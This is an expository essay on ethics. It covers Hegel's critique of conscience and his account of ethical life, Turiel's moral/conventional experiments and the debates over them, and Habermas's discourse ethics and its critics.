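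Hegel illustrates the danger with a series of attitudes, each further from any outside standard. The hypocrite knows that his act is wrong and passes it off as good. The probabilist, whom Hegel associates with Jesuit casuistry, still believes that he needs a reason, but he acts with an easy conscience if he can find one good one, even the opinion of a single theologian whom others contradict. Another person thinks a good intention is enough. Since every action has something to be said for it, he can excuse theft as charity to the poor, or running away in battle as care for his family. Someone else relies on sincere conviction alone. The series ends with what Hegel calls irony, which he blames on the Romantic writer Friedrich von Schlegel. The ironist knows the principles that other people take seriously, but he regards himself as master of those principles and plays with them as he pleases.

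Hegel has two good arguments against using conviction as the standard of right action. If conviction makes an action right, nobody who is convinced can be mistaken. Yet people who hold this view usually admit that they might be mistaken, and then treat the mistake as trivial, which Hegel compares to misremembering whether yesterday's cabbage was fresh or pickled.

Hegel's other argument is that if a man's conviction justifies what he does, other people's conviction that he is a criminal justifies them in punishing him. He made his own conviction supreme in order to be free, but the same principle leaves him subject to theirs. He experiences the punishment only as force, because for him justice is whatever he is convinced of.

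These arguments don't apply directly to Kant, who never held that sincerity makes an action right. Hegel connects Kant to that view through the emptiness charge, because he thinks people who start from duty for duty's sake will find no content in it and fall back on their own convictions. If Kant's test rules out even a few maxims, then a Kantian conscience does answer to something beyond itself and need not end in Schlegel's position. Hegel could still say that the test leaves most of life undecided, and that people may fill in the rest as they like.

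### Family, civil society and state

Hegel writes that in an ethical community it is easy to say what a person must do, because he only has to follow the well-known rules of his own situation. These duties come from his relationships, which Hegel groups under the family, civil society and the state.

For Hegel, members of a family love one another and think of themselves as members, not as separate owners who have made a bargain. Marriage requires the free consent of both partners, but Hegel denies that it is a contract because it aims at a permanent bond, though he accepts divorce as an unfortunate possibility. Much of what family members owe one another is therefore not set out in any agreement.

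Civil society is the world of work, trade and the courts. Adults pursue their own aims there, but Hegel observes that they can satisfy them only through other people. A baker who cares only about his income still has to learn what his customers want. Through his trade he also acquires skills, a standing among his fellows and a place in what Hegel calls a corporation, an association that supports its members like a second family. Civil society also has laws about property and contracts, which settle the question about the deposit that Hegel thought Kant's test could not answer, because they already establish that the money belongs to the depositor.

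For Hegel, the state is the political community in which citizens consciously share a common life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the place where a person is at once a family member, a participant in civil society and a citizen. Hegel thinks that in the state, people's love for their families and the support they give each other through work become a patriotic attachment to fellow citizens.

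Hegel argues that people who accept such duties become freer. A duty restricts someone who wants to keep every possibility open, but it frees him from the pull of his impulses and from endlessly brooding over what he ought to do. A new parent who gets up at night for a crying child doesn't have to work out from first principles whether to go.

*Sittlichkeit* comes from *Sitte*, the German for custom, and Hegel stresses the connection. He says that ethical conduct becomes second nature and that education aims to make it habitual. But he doesn't think that a practice creates a duty just by being customary. In his view, family, civil society and state bind their members because free people need them, and he spends most of the book trying to prove it. A group could drop a mere convention without losing anything essential, but Hegel thinks that people who dropped the family or the rule of law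 would lose part of their freedom.

He also expects people to understand why their institutions deserve support. Someone may begin by living in an ethical order without reflecting on it, come to trust it, and then gain insight into the reasons for it. Hegel considers this an advance, though he thinks only philosophical thinking gives adequate knowledge of why the institutions bind. He regards pure habit as deadening, and told his students that a person who feels completely at home in life is already mentally dying. Institutions must also make insight possible. Governments must publish their laws, because citizens can't see the point of laws they don't know about. Hegel defends trial by jury on similar grounds. If ordinary jurors can follow the case, there is reason to hope that the accused can too.

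Hegel says that a person may demand good reasons for an obligation, but that this demand "in no way detracts from the right of objectivity". A citizen who sincerely rejects a law must still answer for breaking it. A community's institutions must therefore be ones that its members could endorse if they reasoned well, and their actual agreement doesn't settle whether the institutions meet that standard. What the standard requires in practice depends largely on who decides what the members would endorse.

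In Ana's case, Hegel would look first at her family. She owes her father care because she is his daughter, and her promise makes explicit a duty she already had. But grown children also leave their families and enter civil society, where work is part of an adult's freedom, so both claims on her belong to ethical life. Hegel thinks that genuine clashes of obligation are rare, and that people need virtue in the strict sense when they occur, because following the rules is not enough. Her neighbours' expectation has authority only if there are good reasons for it. Hegel himself might have given her poor reasons, since he reserved work outside the home and full participation in the state for men. Critics object that nothing in his account of marriage or freedom requires this, and that daughters should have the same right to their own insight as sons.

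### Can ethical life be criticised?

Hegel is often said to prefer ethical life to morality. Allen Wood thinks there is some truth in this but that it can badly mislead people. He traces the truth in it to Hegel's early years at Jena, when Hegel was critical of J. G. Fichte, a follower of Kant who had just left the university after accusations of atheism. Philosophers of the time tended to read Kant's moral theory through Fichte's *System of Ethics* (1798). The tone of an early essay supports Wood, since Hegel says there that Kant's procedure, as Kant applies it, is the principle of *Unsittlichkeit*, the opposite of ethical life.

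By 1821 Hegel had given morality a whole part of his book and a right of its own. He calls both morality and ethical life realisations of freedom, and he considers modern people's attention to conscience and intention a gain over the ancient world. He wants people to live in a community where they can examine their consciences and still be at home, so he does not simply prefer ethical life to morality.

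Some of Hegel's remarks suggest that the community always takes precedence over individual conscience. He told his students that it makes no difference to the ethical order whether a particular individual exists, and he says that in an ethical person private conscience has vanished as an independent power. If duties come from existing institutions, it is hard to see how a member of a bad society could have grounds for condemning it. Karl Popper called Hegel the father of modern historicism and totalitarianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most commentators now think Popper was wrong to call Hegel an authoritarian, and they point out that Hegel favoured jury trials and the aims of the Prussian reformers.

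Hegel's best answer is the right of the subjective will, the right to recognise as valid only what one sees to be good. If people have this right, an order wrongs them when it can give them no good reason to support it, however old it is. Hegel thinks this had happened in Athens by the time of Socrates, who searched within himself for the right and the good because the duties his contemporaries recognised could no longer satisfy him. Hegel also says that a law may differ in content from what is right in itself. He holds that rights and duties go together, so a slave, who has no rights, can have no duties. Anyone who accepts this can condemn a slave society by the standard of ethical life itself, without appealing to private conscience.

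Critics can apply the same method to Hegel's own society. He thought that property and work help make people free, but also that the modern economy makes some poverty unavoidable. He feared that the poor would become what he called a rabble, people who inwardly rebel against the rich, the government and society. By his own account they have a reason to rebel, since they lack things that free people need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no convincing solution in his work short of changing the economic system, which is further than he wanted to go.

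In his lectures, Hegel allows an individual to make such a break and take refuge in his inner life only when the world around him is "hollow, spiritless, and unstable". But a member of a corrupt society must rely on his own insight, against what everyone around him accepts, to know that it is hollow enough, and Hegel moved beyond morality partly because such insight is so often mistaken. A Kantian will say that this is when a person needs a principle that doesn't depend on his institutions.

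## Moral rules and social conventions: Turiel's experiments and their critics

Popular accounts of "morality" and "ethics" often use one word for custom and the other for reasoned principle, though they disagree about which is which. These accounts assume that ordinary people distinguish custom from principle, and so see "don't wear pajamas to school" as a different kind of rule from "don't hit people." Otherwise, only philosophers would need two words for them. In the 1970s, Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist at Berkeley, began testing whether children make this distinction.

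### How the test works

Turiel was a student of Lawrence Kohlberg, who, like Jean Piaget before him, held that young children see morality as rules that adults impose. Kohlberg thought that until about the age of six, children call an act wrong because they know it is likely to bring punishment, and that they learn only later to tell moral rules from other rules. Turiel suspected that children could do this much earlier. To show it, he had to find out what kind of judgment a child was making without using the word "moral", which small children don't know.

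Turiel took his criteria from philosophers who had been trying to define morality since the 1950s. R. M. Hare had proposed that moral judgments are universalizable, which Turiel understood to mean that they apply to everyone in similar circumstances, at any place or time. Alan Gewirth had proposed that they are categorical, so that nobody is exempt because of their own wishes or an institution's practices. Both ideas recall Kant's view of the moral law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the philosophers never came close to agreeing on any of these criteria, and Turiel didn't try to settle their dispute.

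The philosopher Stephen Stich describes the procedure in four steps in *The Cognitive Science of Moral Judgment and the Tower of Babel Problem* (2024). A researcher tells the child a short story in which somebody breaks a rule, for example by pushing another child off a swing, and asks whether that was OK. The researcher then asks whether it would be OK in other places and times, such as in a distant town or when the child's grandparents were young. The last question, about authority, is whether it would be OK if the teacher said there was no rule against it. Turiel and his colleagues usually also ask why the act was wrong, but they don't use the reasons to classify the judgment.

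Suppose a girl says that hitting another child is wrong, that it would also be wrong in another country, and that it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. The researchers count her judgment as moral. If she says that wearing pajamas to school is wrong but would be fine at a school that allowed it, they count it as conventional. When asked for reasons, children typically say that hitting hurts, while they explain the pajama rule by mentioning custom, good order or what the teacher wants.

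Between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s, Turiel and his colleagues ran many studies of this kind, and the results overwhelmingly matched his prediction. Most children responded differently to the two kinds of story by their fourth birthday, and often earlier, which refuted the idea that young children see all rules alike. Other researchers later found the same pattern in adults, in people of several nationalities and religions, and in autistic children.

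However, the researchers had chosen their stories in advance as clear examples of each kind. Hitting, stealing and breaking other people's things stood for morality, while chewing gum in class and calling the teacher by her first name stood for convention. The results show that people respond differently to clear cases of the two kinds, but not where the boundary lies or what explains it.

Turiel's explanation is that children work out moral rules for themselves. A child sees someone hurt, connects this with his own experience of pain, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and infers that people ought not to hit each other. If this is right, even a four-year-old's morality rests partly on reasoning. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "people ought not to hit each other" doesn't follow from the judgment that it would be better if nobody were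 hurt, and Turiel doesn't explain how children get from one to the other. The philosopher Susan Dwyer thinks instead that children are born with something like a moral grammar. The four-year-olds' answers are compatible with both views, so they don't show that moral rules come from reason.

### Wrong without harm

By 1983 Turiel had defined the moral domain as judgments about justice, rights and welfare, and much of what he meant by welfare was avoiding harm. Stich reads this definition as a prediction that people taking the test will give the moral pattern of answers when they think an act is harmful or unjust, and the conventional pattern when they think it only breaks a rule.

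The anthropologist Richard Shweder argued that this prediction fails outside the West. In 1987 he, Mahapatra and Miller compared orthodox Hindus living around an old temple in Bhubaneswar, India, with Christians and Jews from a middle-class neighbourhood in Chicago. Both groups condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog. But the Americans saw nothing wrong with an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, or with a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Indians considered both serious offences, and their answers to further questions suggested that they thought the offences were moral ones.

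Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Indians believed that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. They also believed that fish was a "hot" food that might lead the widow to have sex, which would make her husband's spirit suffer. Someone with these beliefs can condemn the son and the widow on the same principle they use to condemn the man who kicks the dog. This is a good reply to the two cases, but it makes Turiel's prediction harder to test, because people who believe that spirits suffer whenever somebody breaks a custom will think that breaking any custom does harm.

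The psychologist Jonathan Haidt tried to avoid this problem by asking people directly whether anyone was hurt. In a 1993 study, he, Koller and Dias told participants about a family who eat their dog after a car kills it, and about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. People in Recife, a poor city in north-eastern Brazil, were more likely to treat such acts as moral offences than people in Philadelphia, and people in the wealthier Brazilian city of Porto Alegre were in between. But social class mattered much more than location, and poorer people were more likely to do so in all three cities. Haidt later wrote that Turiel's definition "does not travel well", though these results suggest that it did not fit everyone in Philadelphia either.

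Haidt didn't use Turiel's questions, however. He asked whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether the act would be wrong in a foreign country where it was customary, but not whether an authority could permit it. Shweder had asked eight questions, including whether the act was a sin and whether it would be wrong if done in secret. Turiel's colleague Judith Smetana rejects punishment as a criterion because people can be punished for breaking any sort of rule. Turiel's group doesn't rely on seriousness either, since they found that people may consider wearing pajamas to school worse than stealing a pencil. Stich concludes that Turiel and his two critics were arguing at cross purposes, because each used a different test to decide which judgments were moral.

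Berniūnas and his colleagues avoided this difficulty in studies published in 2016 and 2020. They asked people in non-Western societies about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or defecating in a Buddhist temple. Like Haidt, they asked whether anyone was harmed, but they kept closely to Turiel's questions about authority and other places. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers about many acts they had called harmless. Stich thinks this shows that Haidt was right, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the question remains open until there are more studies this careful.

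Turiel had already found something similar among Americans. In 1991 he, Hildebrandt and Wainryb published interviews with high school and college students, many of whom said that incest was wrong, that it would be wrong in other countries and that no law could make it right. Yet they typically justified this by appealing to custom or to the psychological, biological or religious order, not to harm or rights. The researchers acknowledged that they could have called these judgments moral, but preferred to keep the word for clearer cases. If that is only a choice of label, Turiel and Haidt may not disagree about incest. Both could say that many people think it wrong everywhere, whatever the law says, and that these people give reasons other than harm.

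### Disgust and hidden harm

Shaun Nichols, a philosopher, proposed in 2002 that emotion explains the pattern better than harm. He thinks children learn rules of every kind from other people, and come to treat a rule as independent of authority when breaking it arouses a strong feeling. Seeing someone suffer arouses such a feeling, but so does seeing something disgusting. Nichols therefore asked participants about Bill, who spits in his glass of water at a dinner party and then drinks it. They tended to say this would be wrong even if the hosts had said it was allowed. Participants who were less easily disgusted were more likely to think the hosts could permit it.

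Royzman, Leeman and Baron repeated the study in 2009 with an additional question: did Bill's action negatively affect anyone? Of their participants, 71% said it did, because of the other guests. Those who saw harm were more likely to object even when the host allowed the action. In another experiment, the researchers measured disgust two weeks before telling people about the disgusting acts. This time, sensitivity to disgust didn't predict whether people thought an act would still be wrong under different social norms, but their ratings of its harm did. Royzman and his colleagues concluded that Turiel was broadly right about harm, but suggested that evolution had built in a rule like "harm no human" and that children don't have to reason their way to it.

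These results undermine Nichols's evidence, since most people didn't regard his example as harmless. They don't explain Berniūnas's finding that participants condemned the act even though they said nobody was harmed.

In 2014, Royzman, Landy and Goodwin suggested a different explanation for such answers. To say whether an act would be wrong if everyone in a country had agreed to allow it, a person has to imagine a society with other rules, and some people do this less readily than others. The researchers gave participants a short test of whether they stop to question their first answer. Those who scored low were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a country where everyone had agreed that it was fine. The researchers speculated that this might explain why Haidt's poorer participants moralized more, but they didn't compare richer and poorer people, so there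 is little reason yet to accept that explanation.

### Harm that people excuse

The usual studies used harmful acts that children might commit in a playground. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, asked 1,635 adults online about harsher ones. Each participant read a story, said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was, and then did the same for an altered version. In one pair of stories, an officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes, either 300 years ago, when whipping was common and legal, or on an American cargo ship in 2004. Many people accepted the earlier whipping but not the later one. The difference was smaller for slavery, which 11% said was OK in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% said was OK in the American South.

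Other pairs of stories varied whether a law or a superior allowed the act. In one pair, a teacher spanks a disruptive pupil, and in another, a sergeant beats elite trainees during mock interrogations.

| Act | Said it was OK when allowed | Said it was OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Beating military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
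| Abusing a prisoner | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many people therefore thought that an authority could make a harmful act acceptable. But in four of the six cases, more than half of the participants still rejected the act when the authorities allowed it. The study shows that the moral pattern is much less reliable for harmful acts than Turiel's school supposed, but it does not show that people generally think of harming others as a breach of convention.

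Ben Fraser objected in 2012 that the stories differed in morally important ways. Three hundred years ago, whipping may have been the only way to keep a lookout sober and protect everyone on board. People may also assume that the Pentagon knows whether rough training is necessary. Someone who reasons like this treats the Pentagon's permission as evidence that the harm serves a good purpose, and doesn't think that permission alone can make cruelty right.

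In *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies* (2015), Quintelier and Fessler answer Fraser with an experiment they had published with De Smet. Both versions of its story took place in 2010 on a ship in international waters, under a flag whose law allowed whipping. In one version the crew always punished drunkenness with whipping and thought it appropriate, while in the other they used food deprivation instead. Participants were more likely to accept the whipping when it was the custom on the ship. The researchers found no sign in participants' explanations that they were relying on the kind of difference Fraser had described.

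In 2009, Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza also repeated part of the original study and asked participants to explain their answers. For acts such as whipping and the torture of terrorists, about 15 to 20% of participants gave answers that didn't fit Turiel's pattern, and about half accepted harsh military training if the authorities allowed it. Many of them cited the trainees' consent or the usefulness of the harm, which are not conventional reasons. The researchers concluded that their results didn't count against Turiel. Machery (2012), in *Delineating the Moral Domain*, disagrees because Turiel predicted that people who condemn an act as harmful will condemn it everywhere, whether or not it is useful.

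Machery is right about the prediction, but the explanations matter for a different reason. A person who accepts torture because it might save lives is making a moral judgment, even if a mistaken one, so someone who is reasoning about harm can give answers that Turiel's test counts as conventional.

Quintelier and Fessler also criticise the standard test. If a child imagines a school with no rule against pajamas, he has no reason left to think pajamas are wrong. If he imagines a school with no rule against hitting, he probably still assumes that the victims object and that most people disapprove, so he may condemn the hitting because it still goes against convention in other ways. A fair test would remove every convention against both acts. That seems right, but Quintelier and Fessler include the victim's consent among the things that might vary, and consent is more than a convention. A boxer's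 agreement to fight changes whether his opponent wrongs him. If researchers remove every objection a victim could have, they may no longer be asking about the same wrong.

### Recent studies of children

Yazdi and her colleagues gave the same stories to 268 children aged five to ten in Canada, India, Iran and Korea (*The Role of Culture in the Development of Prejudice and Moral Reasoning*, 2022). The Canadian children rated acts such as hitting and tearing up another child's drawing as clearly worse than acts such as wearing a bathing suit to school. Older Indian children made a similar distinction. The Korean and Iranian children's ratings of the two kinds of act didn't differ reliably, and the difference was smallest in Iran.

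Yazdi suspected that the stories were the problem. Some of the acts that Western researchers call conventional are linked to religious practices that Iranian courts enforce, so an Iranian child might have reasons to take them seriously that a Canadian child would not. She consulted people in Iran and added breaches of custom that had no legal consequences. With these stories, Iranian children also separated the two kinds of act. This method risks circularity, because a researcher who keeps changing the examples until the expected pattern appears will always find it. Yazdi had a specific reason for her change, which makes the result more persuasive. The result also means that nobody can tell which acts are conventional in a country without knowing what people there think is at stake.

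Yucel, Brence and Vaish (2026), in *No Fair!*, asked 62 American four-year-olds, children of the age on which Turiel's case depends, about hitting, wearing pajamas to school and unfair sharing. As expected, the children rated hitting as much worse than wearing pajamas. But they rated taking more than one's share as only about as bad as breaking a classroom convention, even when both children sharing had done the same amount of work. When asked whether the unfair acts belonged with the harmful ones or with the breaches of convention, the children gave no consistent answer. These results don't fit Turiel's definition well, because his school counts fairness as a moral matter.

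An earlier study by Fitton and Dowker suggested that children may respond mainly to how serious an offence is, rather than its kind. When the researchers compared moral and conventional offences that children considered equally serious, the children no longer distinguished between them. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, nevertheless summarise the research as showing that three- and four-year-olds typically think hitting would be wrong even if adults allowed it. They also say that most children everywhere condemn unprovoked violence, though cultures differ on whether people may use force to defend their honour or on an authority's orders.

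### Psychopaths and blame

Some philosophers have used the test to decide who deserves blame. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of it to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders, all charged with murder or manslaughter. The psychopaths treated moral and conventional offences alike, while the others distinguished them much as ordinary adults do. Neil Levy argued that psychopaths therefore don't understand what makes an act morally wrong. He says that for them, hurting someone is no worse than double-parking, so they are much less responsible than a normal person who does the same harm, and perhaps not responsible at all.

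Levy argues that blame depends on understanding, and he doesn't address whether the psychopath could have acted otherwise. Manuel Vargas and Nichols reply that people also blame those who break conventional rules, so a psychopath who knows that others forbid an act may know enough to deserve blame. The evidence that psychopaths lack moral understanding has also weakened. In 2012, Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 offenders whether acts would be wrong if no authority forbade them, and found that those with higher psychopathy scores did no worse overall.

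### Whether the moral domain is a local category

The early results encouraged some philosophers to think that the distinction between moral and other rules is an ancient and universal feature of the human mind. Machery doubts this, because the distinction looks neat only when researchers use a narrow range of examples. With a wider range, the features that Turiel grouped together don't always occur together. Machery asks whether people everywhere distinguish moral rules from other rules, or whether the distinction is a cultural invention found only in some societies.

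Stich supports the second possibility with evidence about language. According to the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, every known language has words for "good", "bad" and something like "ought", but some have no word for "moral". Stich cites researchers who say that Hindi has no such word, and others who doubt that Chinese has a good translation. If the category is local, an English speaker who asks which of another society's rules are moral may be imposing a division that its members don't make.

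The lack of a word for "moral" is weak evidence by itself that a group lacks the category. Latin had no such adjective before Cicero coined one, but this hardly shows that earlier Romans saw no difference between murder and bad manners. Four-year-olds don't know the word either, and that doesn't show they lack the category. To show that a group lacks it, researchers would have to show that its members don't distinguish moral rules from conventional ones.

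Machery, Stich and the anthropologist Joe Henrich designed a questionnaire to test whether people distinguish moral judgments from other kinds. It lists twenty judgments, such as that fair-skinned people should use sunscreen on the beach, which many Americans think, or that thieves should have their hands cut off, which Machery says many members of the Kuna tribe in Panama think. Participants say whether they agree, and then whether their own judgment is a moral one or some other kind. If people draw the distinction, their answers should fall into two main groups, whereas three groups would count against it. However, the second question is hard to put to people whose language has no word for "moral", and they matter most to Machery's hypothesis.

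According to the abstract of a talk in *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Machery reported new data on religion. Turiel had held that religious affiliation makes no difference to how people separate moral from conventional rules, and Haidt that it widens the range of rules they treat as moral. Machery's data fitted neither view, because the range varied but religion didn't simply widen it.

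If Machery is right, anthropologists should stop assuming that every society has a morality, in the descriptive sense, separate from its religion, law and manners. That wouldn't settle whether some rules bind everyone. Kant would say that learning how people sort their rules can't show which rules are valid, and the same caution applies to Turiel's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that writers in Turiel's school sometimes show that people judge an act to be morally wrong and then write as if they had shown that it is wrong.

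### Obligations that conventions create

The rule that British drivers keep left is a convention. Parliament could change it, and nobody thinks the French do wrong by driving on the right. But a driver who keeps right on a busy British road does something seriously wrong, because he may kill someone. He would have a duty to avoid endangering people even without the convention, but the convention determines what that duty requires of him there. A rule can therefore be conventional even though the obligation to follow it is not merely conventional.

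Turiel's questions can give either result for this driver, depending on how a researcher describes what he does. Most people would say that driving on the right would be fine if the law required it, which makes the offence look conventional. They would also say that driving into oncoming traffic would be wrong even if a policeman allowed it, which makes it look moral. Royzman and his colleagues try to separate acts that are harmful in themselves from acts that do harm only because of existing norms, such as upsetting people by wearing pajamas to work. By that standard, driving on the wrong side belongs in the second group, since it is dangerous only because other people keep left, but that doesn't make it less serious.

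The son in Bhubaneswar may be in a similar position. Suppose his father's soul is in no danger, and the ban on haircuts is an arbitrary way of showing respect for the dead. If his whole family sees a haircut as an insult, he may still wrong them by having one. In a society where sons showed respect by cutting their hair, they would have the opposite duty for the same reason.

Many obligations need both custom and reasoned principle, so the contrast between the two is less sharp than popular accounts suggest. Conventions are still open to criticism, because a convention creates an obligation only if there is some further reason to follow it. Drivers have such a reason to keep left, for example, when they rely on one another to do so. A custom that gives nobody such a reason is backed only by the disapproval of the people who keep it.

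Turiel's questions would help Ana sort out the claims on her. If she thinks a daughter could rightly leave a town where nobody expected her to stay, she regards her neighbours' rule as a convention. If she thinks breaking her promise would be wrong even if the whole town approved, she regards the promise as a moral matter. If her father relied on the local custom when he planned his old age, the custom could also give her some obligation to him even without a promise. But the test only sorts judgments about wrongs into moral and conventional ones. It doesn't cover whether the life abroad is worth wanting, which is what many philosophers mean by an ethical question as opposed to a moral one.

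## Habermas and Dworkin: how to live and what we owe to others

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that whether a life is worth wanting and whether an act wrongs somebody are questions that allow different kinds of answer. In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal* (1961), he described a "region of the ethical" in which people are attracted to various pictures of an ideal life, such as ascetic withdrawal, personal honour or devotion to the service of others. The same person may be attracted to each at different times, although nobody could live by all of them at once. On Strawson's minimal account, morality consists of the shared rules that a society needs in order to exist. Its members don't need to share an ideal. Anyone who makes moral demands on other people has to acknowledge some demands on himself.

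Jürgen Habermas and Ronald Dworkin later drew nearly the same distinction, using "ethics" for how to live and "morality" for how to treat other people. This is roughly the contrast philosophers draw between the good, which is what makes a life go well, and the right, which is what people may demand of one another. Habermas holds that a moral requirement always overrides an ethical consideration, while Dworkin holds that ethics and morality each help determine what the other requires.

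### Three uses of practical reason

Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, separated morality from ethics only at the beginning of the 1990s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his theory of "discourse ethics" at first covered norms and values of every kind. After drawing the distinction, he remarked that he should have called the theory a discourse theory of morality.

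Habermas distinguishes three uses of practical reason, the reasoning by which people decide what to do. A student who is thinking of becoming a doctor might need all of them. When she asks how to get into medical school, she uses reason pragmatically. She takes her aim for granted and looks for a way to achieve it. The answer depends on the facts and on what she wants, and nobody else has to agree.

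When a student asks whether medicine is the right life for her, her question is ethical. The answer has to make sense given her history and the traditions she grew up in. People who know her well can help, and may notice if she is deceiving herself. Another student could properly reach a different answer. Groups also ask ethical questions when they consider how they want to live together, and the people who share the group's values have to agree on the answer.

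Suppose she also wonders whether she may lie on her application. This is a moral question, because the lie could deprive another applicant of a place. The answer must be one that everyone affected could accept, including the applicants who are rejected.

Habermas allows that people can discuss many issues both ethically and morally. Citizens who debate immigration, for instance, may ask what kind of country they want to live in, and also what they owe to people outside it. But he holds that ethical deliberation must stay within the limits of what morality permits, and that no ethical value can outweigh a moral norm.

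Habermas's reason for separating ethics from morality begins with the loss of a shared religion, which once told people both how to live and what they owed to others. In *Communicative Ethics*, part of *The Inclusion of the Other*, Habermas (1998) imagines a community that has lost this common ground. Its members still argue about moral questions and expect reasons to settle them. They first try to agree on a way of life, but their ideas of a good life conflict. If they also refuse to fight or to settle for a mere truce, about all they still share is the practice of arguing with one another, so Habermas looks for the basis of morality in that practice. He presents the story as an idealised development that could have happened, not as history.

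### Testing a norm

Habermas tests moral norms by the principle of universalization (U). A norm is valid when everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for each person's interests and values. The more general principle behind (U), called (D), is that a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could agree to it in practical discourse. Habermas uses "discourse" to mean argument in which people try to convince one another by reasons alone.

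Suppose a valley has too little water for the summer, and someone proposes that every household get the same amount. The residents work out what would happen if everyone followed this norm. A couple would have plenty, while a family of seven would run short. The family can't accept that, and the couple can't give them a good reason to, so the norm fails.

Somebody then proposes an equal amount of water for each person, with extra for medical treatment. A farmer objects that his crop will die. His loss counts, and the others may have to add compensation to the rule, but he can see that drinking water matters more than his harvest. A devout family asks for enough water to wash before prayer. Their neighbours can understand what the family would lose under the rule without sharing their faith, and cases like this are why Habermas mentions values as well as interests. People downstream must have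 a say too, because the rule has side effects for them. The revised rule is valid if all these people accept it for such reasons, but not if they accept it only because the farmer owns the pump and threatens to turn it off.

Under Kant's test, each resident could have examined the rule alone. Habermas objects that Kant expected a person to imagine himself in everyone else's place, which works only if people live in fairly similar ways. The couple might never have thought about washing before prayer. Habermas quotes the American philosopher Thomas McCarthy, who says that the emphasis moves to "what all can will in agreement to be a universal norm". Discussion also helps answer Hegel's complaint that Kant's test has no content, since the participants bring their own proposals and interests.

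Real discourse, however, can never include everyone a norm concerns, because some of them are infants and others are not yet born. Habermas allows participants to speak for those who are absent, but then two people could in principle represent everybody else, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what advantage they would have over one careful person thinking alone. The question is fair, though less troubling in the valley, where most residents can correct other people's mistakes about them.

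A norm that passes (U) is not a convention, because the residents couldn't make the equal-household rule valid by voting for it while the large family went thirsty. But Habermas doesn't think valid norms exist independently of people either. When people agree for good reasons on a norm, their agreement helps make it valid, whereas agreeing for good reasons that a bridge is safe only provides evidence of its safety. Although people can shape the norms they live under, they can't choose the conditions under which their agreement counts.

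### What people assume when they argue

Habermas tries to base (U) on what people already take for granted when they argue. Anyone who sincerely tries to convince others must assume that nobody with something relevant to say may be shut out, that all participants have an equal chance to contribute, that they mean what they say, and that only the better reasons decide the outcome. To identify such assumptions, Habermas looks for statements that contradict what a speaker must assume in making them, such as "It is raining but I don't believe it" or a chairman's claim that he convinced the committee by keeping the dissenters out of the room.

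He then argues that if people discuss norms under these conditions, only reasons that give equal weight to everyone's interests and values can affect the result. He derives (U) from this step, but hardly anyone accepts it as a proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names one possible exception among Habermas's followers and none among his critics.

Their doubt is understandable. Mathematicians arguing about a proof follow the same rules, but nobody infers from this that a proof must serve everyone's interests. A devout community might hear all its members on equal terms and still become convinced that priests deserve privileges because God wills it. Habermas could reply that an outsider would not accept this reason, but the rules of argument alone don't show that the community must justify its norms to outsiders.

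Habermas later backed away from the claim that (U) can be logically derived and presented it as a hypothesis, supported partly by an account of how modern societies developed. He also says that the shared features of communication are not enough to show that members of a particular community ought to adopt an egalitarian morality that includes everyone.

In *A Critical Analysis of Jurgen Habermas's Discourse Theory of Morality*, Dana thinks that Habermas's theory depends on a substantial view of what human beings are, although Habermas meant it to be neutral between such views. Dana asks why every participant deserves an equal chance to speak. The natural answer is that human beings command one another's respect, which is itself a substantial view of this kind. Dana, who teaches philosophy at Addis Ababa University, also doubts that everybody has lived through the loss of a religious view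 of the world. He says that this part of Habermas's story doesn't describe how an average African sees things, so Habermas can't claim that a theory relying on it holds for all cultures.

Habermas replies that the rules of argument aren't moral rules, so his reasoning isn't circular. Letting everyone into a discussion doesn't imply that everyone has the same rights outside it, and the duty to speak truthfully in an argument applies to people as arguers. As for neutrality, he assumes that people in every culture argue, at least informally, and that nothing else could replace argument.

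This reply avoids the circle, but if the rules bind people only while they argue, a slaveholder can follow them scrupulously with other slaveholders and never argue with a slave. To condemn him, Habermas needs the further premise that the slaveholder owes the slave a justification, which is already a moral premise. The political theorist Seyla Benhabib thinks that (U) is redundant and that (D) should rest openly on the moral premises of universal respect and equal reciprocity. Her version persuades only people who accept those premises, but it avoids the false claim that the slaveholder has contradicted himself.

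### Whether values and norms stay apart

Benhabib also objects to the line between ethics and morality, because people redraw it as they argue. For a long time, for example, men treated what a husband did at home as a private matter of how a family chose to live. Women who objected made it a matter of justice. A philosopher who decides beforehand which questions concern the good life may side with people who would rather not discuss them.

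Habermas can accept most of this criticism. It would succeed against a fixed list of private topics, but he sorts questions by what people ask, not by topic. A wife can therefore raise a moral objection to an arrangement that her husband calls a way of life.

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a different problem in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Nearly everyone can agree to a norm against cruelty, but people need to recognise cruelty to apply it. Putnam describes a father who teases his son until the boy cries, and insists that the tears aren't serious and the boy must learn to take it. The father accepts the norm but denies that he has broken it. If the meaning of "cruel" belongs to ethics, and ethical answers hold only for people who share certain values, then the moral norm has no settled content.

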